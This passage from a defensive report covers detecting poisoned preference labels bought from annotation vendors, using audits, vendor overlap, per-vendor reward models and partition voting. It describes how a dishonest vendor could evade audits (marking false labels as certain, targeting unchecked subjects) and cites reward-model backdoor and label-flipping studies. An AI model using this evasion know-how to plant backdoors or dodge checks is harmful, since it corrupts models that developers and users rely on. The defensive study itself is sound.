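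Sampling each annotator's work separately is effective against someone who falsifies much of their own work. The calculation again gives a sample of about 55 items for an annotator who reverses half of their labels, but about 800 for one who reverses only an eighth. Auditing 800 items per person is too expensive for a client with hundreds of annotators, but it can group them by reviewer or team lead and audit each group.

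The client can also draw extra items with unusual wording, though like any search for odd phrases, this helps only against a conspicuous trigger.

Software can also choose which items to audit. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) studied a large programme for labelling search data, in which about 10% of labels were wrong. A random audit had to cover 80% of the tasks to find 80% of the errors. Auditing the tasks that a model rated most likely to contain errors was considerably more efficient. But such a model is trained on honest mistakes, and deliberate ones may look different.

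*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) considers a setting where an AI model proposes labels with confidence scores and a person can be asked to verify them. If the vendor supplies the scores and the client checks mainly uncertain labels, a dishonest manager can avoid most checks simply by marking the false labels as certain.

Some of the sample should therefore always be random, so that no part of the data is safe from inspection. The client also has to correct for uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate. In the cybersecurity audit, the two wrong labels were among 25 that the researchers had drawn from a group of 149 doubtful tasks. Two errors in 90 would suggest a rate of 2.2%, but that group made up only a small part of the 1,400 tasks, and the weighted estimate is

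(149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) ≈ 0.85%

or about 12 wrong labels.

### Spot checks in distributed computing

Computer scientists worked on a related problem around 2001. Projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent calculations to volunteers' computers, and some volunteers might return false results. A project could check the results by having several computers repeat every calculation and vote, but this at least doubles the work.

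In *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2001), Sarmenta proposed spot-checking, which takes less work. The project checks each result with a small probability q. If it catches a worker returning a false result, it discards everything that worker has submitted and, where possible, bans the worker.

The penalty is what makes a few checks so effective. A saboteur who falsifies many results will almost certainly be caught and lose all of them, while one who falsifies very few does little damage. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives an approximate upper limit on the average share of false results that remain when saboteurs choose the best compromise:

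1 / (q × n × e) × f / (1 − f)

Here n is the number of results per worker, f is the share of workers who are saboteurs, and e is about 2.718. If 5% of workers are saboteurs, each worker returns 120 results, and the project checks 10% of them, at most about 0.16% of accepted results will be false, whereas 5% could be false without checks.

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) focuses more on paid participants who claim credit for work they have not done. In its basic method, the project calculates a few results in advance and gives them to the participant without revealing which inputs produced them. A participant who does the whole job will find all those inputs. If there are ten, a participant who does only half the job has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding them all.

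This method does not work for preference labels. It relies on calculations that are hard to reverse, whereas nobody can tell from the label "answer A is better" which pair of answers it belongs to. The method also proves only that somebody did the work, and a saboteur could do all of it and then lie about the results that matter.

Spot-checking carries over better, but its main assumption, that one wrong result proves the worker unreliable, does not hold for human judgement. If an honest annotator's labels differ from the expected answers on 25% of items, the annotator has only a 3% chance of passing all 12 checks. A client that applied Sarmenta's rule literally would ban nearly everyone. The rule suits factual labels better, but even there the client should allow for a few honest mistakes.

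Sarmenta also assumes that a trustworthy project hands out the work and keeps the records. If the vendor does both, the client has to treat the whole vendor as a single worker. Suppose the vendor alters 250 records and the client audits a random 1% of its deliveries. If outsiders could always recognise an altered record, the audit would expose the vendor 92% of the time. The client could then discard all the vendor's deliveries, including the batches that had passed. With preference data, the same audit would probably draw two or three altered records, but nobody could tell them from ordinary disagreement.

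Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) note in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* that checking a result often takes as much work as producing it. The same applies to comparison labels, because an outside auditor has to read both answers in full.

### Who relabels the items and what it costs

The outsiders need the same instructions as the vendor's annotators and similar qualifications, or the audit will mostly measure the difference between the two groups. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a client that used its own researchers as auditors could see a mismatch rate of about 37% without any sabotage. A second vendor can do the relabelling if it is independent of the first. Either way, the people who relabel should receive the items as ordinary tasks.

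The client also needs to know how often honest people disagree on these items. It can have two outsiders label every audit item and use their rate of disagreement as the baseline for comparison. At the invented price of $5 per judgement, labelling 7,500 items twice would cost $75,000, compared with $600,000 for the 120,000 judgements in the order. Demonstrations or expert work could cost many times more per item.

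The client can spread the audit over several deliveries. Six weekly samples of 1,250 items add up to 7,500, which is enough to detect an attack that reverses 4% of labels throughout the order. The client would probably miss an attack that reversed labels at the same rate in only one week.

### Keeping the audit unpredictable

The client can reveal audit items after the audit, provided it never reuses them as tests and the vendor can't revise the batch. But the vendor must not learn how the client chooses them. If it discovers that the client always checks politics and never checks questions in Hungarian, it can put false labels on the Hungarian questions. The client should therefore vary the subjects it checks from batch to batch and draw at least a few items from every part of the data.

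Feedback can reveal the audit pattern, just as it can reveal gold items. Markov and colleagues describe regular calibration sessions that reviewed cases where outside annotators and internal auditors disagreed. A client that distrusts its vendor should take the cases for such sessions from a separate sample, not from the secret audit.

### When an audit looks suspicious

If a client audits six weekly batches from an honest vendor at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four. The client should therefore respond to a suspicious result by keeping the batch out of training and drawing a new sample, without telling the vendor why. Relabelling the same items would not be enough, since an honest batch may have failed only because the sample happened to include many disputed items.

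If the new sample confirms the result, the client can collect more outside opinions on the mismatched items and check whether those items share a subject, a reviewer or a date. A misunderstood instruction is still the most likely explanation, though the reference labels may also be wrong. In the cybersecurity audit, the researchers checked the source material whenever a reviewer contradicted an existing label. Preference data has no source material to check, so the client may never learn whether the mismatches were deliberate.

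A client could decide in advance what error rate in an audit would lead it to have labels redone. Markov and colleagues periodically trained models on separate halves of their dataset and used each model to flag doubtful labels in the other half. They then audited some of the flagged items and, if more than 30% were wrong, had all the flagged items labelled again. A client using this method should train the checking model on another supplier's data, because if the same vendor biased both halves in the same way, the two models could learn the same bias and flag nothing.

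When the evidence points to deliberate alteration, the client should preserve its copies and logs before confronting the vendor. It should also re-audit the vendor's earlier batches, concentrating on the subject where it found the problem, because the original audits may not have covered it.

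## Buying the same labels from several vendors

A client that already buys from several vendors can send some items to two of them and compare the answers. This is similar to an audit, in which the client pays outsiders to relabel items after delivery, but the check is built into the original orders. Neither vendor knows which items the other has received, and an intruder has no stored answers to look up, as there would be with gold items. The client can also train on the extra labels.

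### How much overlap to buy

Suppose the client divides the invented order of 40,000 items equally between vendors A and B. Each item needs three labels at $5 each. If the client picks 4,000 items at random and sends them to both vendors, each vendor receives 22,000 items and the cost rises by 10%. Since 4,000 of vendor A's 22,000 items are shared, there is an 18% chance that B also labels any given item A alters.

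| Share of items sent to both vendors | Extra cost | Chance that an altered item is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30,000 | 10% |
| 10% | $60,000 | 18% |
| 25% | $150,000 | 40% |
| 100% | $600,000 | 100% |

With a 10% overlap, a vendor that alters 20 items has a 98% chance of altering at least one shared item. The overlap is useful when the answer is a matter of fact, but for preferences it is as weak as an audit of the same size. If honest vendors disagree on 25% of items, they will produce about 1,000 mismatches among the 4,000 shared items, and reversing 200 of vendor A's labels would add only about 18.

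As with audits, the client can detect more by checking one subject at a time. Suppose 40 of the order's 400 items about one politician go to both vendors. If A reverses half of its labels on that politician, the expected number of mismatches rises from 10 to 20. Chance would produce at least 20 mismatches less than once in 1,000 times. Sending all 400 items to both vendors would cost only another $5,400.

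A client could send the whole order to both vendors and train only on the items where they agree. B would agree with about 50 of A's 200 reversed labels, so the poisoning rate would fall from 0.5% to about 0.17%. But the client would pay twice as much and lose about a quarter of its items, including many of the close judgements.

### Finding out which vendor is wrong

Comparing labels from two vendors shows where they disagree, but not which vendor is wrong. The client can judge the roughly 1,000 disputed items itself or send them to a third vendor for about $15,000. The third vendor's labels help the client settle those disputes, but they can't expose items to which A and B give the same wrong label, because the client sends only the disputed ones.

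If three vendors share random samples of items with one another, the client can estimate each vendor's error rate without knowing any correct answers. For questions with two possible answers, A and B disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, their error rates e_A and e_B determine their rate of disagreement, d_AB:

1 − 2d_AB = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together the three equations yield

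(1 − 2e_A)² = (1 − 2d_AB)(1 − 2d_AC) / (1 − 2d_BC)

For example, if vendor A disagrees with B on 30% of items and with C on 30%, and B and C disagree with each other on 20%, then A is wrong on about 24% of items and B and C are each wrong on about 11%.

The estimate can be badly misleading if two vendors' errors are not independent. Suppose all three vendors are each wrong on 15% of items, but B and C use the same subcontractor and disagree with each other on only 5%. A then disagrees with each of them on 25.5%. The formula puts A's error rate at 24% and the others' below 3%, so the client might dismiss A even though it is as accurate as the others.

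### Shared mistakes in independently written programs

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the programs vote. They assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs.

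The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Taking programs from two universities did not prevent this, since all the common faults found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision.

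Supporters of the voting method objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been only about 0.0001%.

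One likely reason vendors make the same mistakes is that some items are hard for everyone to label. Suppose two vendors each label the same 1,000 items and get 10% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 items. But if each gets 40% of the hardest 200 items wrong and 2.5% of the rest, both will be wrong on about 32, even if the vendors have nothing in common.

Different vendors can make the same honest mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. These shared mistakes matter less for detecting sabotage, because an honest vendor has no particular reason to repeat the false labels an attacker puts on chosen items. The more serious risk is that one attacker can influence both vendors.

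### What the vendors may have in common

Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers deliberately search for common causes of failure. They mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A client can search for common causes among its vendors, starting with ownership. Scale AI owns Outlier, for example, so a client that buys labels from both is relying on one company.

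Two separately owned vendors may still use the same subcontractor. The subcontractor would see every item that both vendors pass on to it, and could either avoid tampering with those items or give both copies the same false label. Vendors may also depend on the same software, so a single attack on a package such as LiteLLM could let an intruder into several of them.

Freelancers who work for both vendors are less of a concern if each vendor assigns items at random. Suppose each vendor has 1,000 annotators, and 100 people work for both. If the vendors share 4,000 items and each collects three labels per item, there would be only about four cases in total where one of those 100 people got the same item from both vendors. A group that compared notes could find more of the shared items.

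If annotators at two vendors secretly consult chatbots, their labels may be suspiciously similar even if the vendors have no business connection and the chatbots are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated direct relationship, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

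The client should ask each vendor about its owners, subcontractors, annotation software and use of language models, and require notice of any changes. A compromised vendor may lie, so the client can also compare the vendors' mistakes. If it buys from four vendors, for example, it can count how often each pair gets the same factual items wrong. Difficult items raise the count for every pair, so the client has reason to look for a connection if one pair shares far more mistakes than the others.

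### Honest differences between vendors

When Meta built Llama 2, it noticed that demonstrations from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. Meta treated this as a reason to check data quality, not as a sign of tampering.

*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from two commercial vendors, a group of experts and two language models. Each labelled the same 2,000 customer reviews, noting what people used the products for. The researchers then trained an identical small model on each set of labels. GPT-4's labels gave better results than the vendors' labels and matched the experts' labels. The experts were the researchers themselves, who also labelled the test reviews, so the test may have favoured their own reading of the task. A difference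 in quality like this can arise without an attack.

An honest vendor's habits, such as a preference for long answers, will usually show up across many subjects. A sudden difference on one subject is more suspicious, though a change in instructions or staff could also cause it. The client should therefore record how each pair of vendors normally differs before it looks for attacks.

### A reward model for each vendor

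If every record is tagged with its vendor, the client can train a separate reward model on each vendor's preference data and run all the models on the same pairs of answers. It should compare which answer each model scores higher, and by how much, not the absolute scores. The client can then audit the subjects on which one vendor's model disagrees with all the others.

The comparison can only reveal behaviour that the test pairs bring out, so it would miss a backdoor like the one Rando and Tramèr planted unless the pairs included the trigger. *SAFER* found that reversing a small, carefully selected set of labels substantially lowered reward models' safety scores but hardly changed their scores for general chat, so a client that compared the models only on chat would have missed the drop in safety.

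*SAFER* also identified 32 safety-related features inside a reward model and used them to rate how strongly each training pair supported safe behaviour. Removing a small number of the lowest-rated pairs improved the model's safety score. A client could compare these ratings across vendors to see whose data pushed the model in an unsafe direction, although the paper did not test that use.

### Voting among the models

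The client can also let the models vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a version of this for image classifiers. They divide the training data into k parts, train one model on each part and choose the answer that gets the most votes. Adding or removing one training image affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote. The result is therefore guaranteed to withstand this many additions or removals, rounded down:

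(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

The winner needs one extra vote if the method would break a tie in favour of the runner-up.

The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. In the second version of the method, only the labels can be false, so only the labels are divided and every model can learn from all the images.

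| Number of parts | Accuracy if images may be altered | Accuracy if only labels may be altered | Label changes that half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 89.0% | 392 |

The much smaller loss in the second version is encouraging for clients that supply the texts and buy only the labels.

Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by a calculation on the image, regardless of who supplied it. If one vendor altered thousands of records, the altered records would end up in nearly all the parts. A client can instead make one part for each vendor, so that a compromised vendor controls only one vote, however many records it alters. Levine and Feizi did not test this version, but the same reasoning applies if the vendors are really separate.

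With five vendors, it takes three compromised vendors to overturn a unanimous vote, two to overturn a 4–1 vote, and one to overturn a 3–2 vote. An attack using two vendors therefore fails only if the three honest reward models agree on the right answer. Suppose each honest model picks the better answer in 75% of pairs and their errors are independent. Without an attack, the majority is right 90% of the time. If one compromised model always votes for the wrong answer on the targeted pairs, this falls to 74%, and with two, to 42%. Honest models that make the same mistakes gain less from voting, but they hold up better against two compromised vendors because they agree more often.

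According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is true and the client uses the most data-efficient training method. Even so, five vendors divide the data into very few parts. An attacker who controls a tiny vendor has as much voting power as one who controls the largest. Voting also doesn't help with subjects or languages that only one vendor covers, because the models trained on the other vendors' labels have learned little about them.

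Voting is also difficult with language models, because they rarely write identical answers. It works with reward models, which only choose between answers. The client should count these choices instead of averaging scores. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models became more confident in their wrong choices as the poisoning rate rose, so one poisoned model could outweigh several clean ones in an average.

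### Training methods that discount wrong labels

A client can keep all the data together and use a training method that limits the influence of doubtful labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction, δ, to each comparison in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + δ)))

If a label names A the winner when B deserves a much higher score, a large correction δ can account for the label without changing the scores as much. A penalty keeps most corrections at zero. Together, the correction and penalty limit how much any one record can influence the scores. If B is ahead by five points and the label wrongly names A, the record has 99% of the maximum influence in ordinary training and 50% with the penalty set to 0.5.

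The method did better than standard training in simulated robot tasks with three kinds of artificial label error. It also improved the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogue and summarisation, even before the researchers added any errors. They take this as a sign that the original datasets already contained a small percentage of wrong labels.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method can recover the true scores, even if the wrong labels are deliberate, as long as their number grows more slowly than the dataset. If s of n labels are wrong, the upper bound on the error includes a term proportional to s / n. If a vendor falsifies a constant share of the dataset, this term does not shrink as the client buys more data.

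The same number of false labels does more harm when they are coordinated. Suppose honest annotators prefer answer A over answer B 60% of the time. Reversing a random 10% of the labels reduces A's share to 58%, so A still wins. Reversing the same number of labels, but only ones that favor A, reduces its share to 50%, a tie.

If the attacker supplies most of the data on a subject, a method that discounts unusual labels may discount the honest ones. Suppose 400 comparisons concern a politician and a rival. A compromised vendor supplies 300 of them and always favours the politician, while the other vendors' 100 labels are evenly split. The combined data favour the politician by 350 to 50, so the method may treat the 50 honest labels for the rival as errors.

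The vendor tag lets the client test how all the data from one vendor affects the model. The client can train one model on all the data and, for each vendor, another model that leaves out that vendor's data, then compare their behaviour. With five vendors of equal size, each of the leave-one-out models still learns from 80% of the data, compared with 20% for a model trained on a single vendor's data. The comparison should cover bias and safety as well as quality, but it would probably still miss a backdoor. Leaving a vendor out also removes anything the model learned only from that vendor. If one vendor supplied all the Hungarian comparisons, the client would need Hungarian data from a second supplier to tell whether a change in behaviour came from removing poisoned data or from having no Hungarian data.
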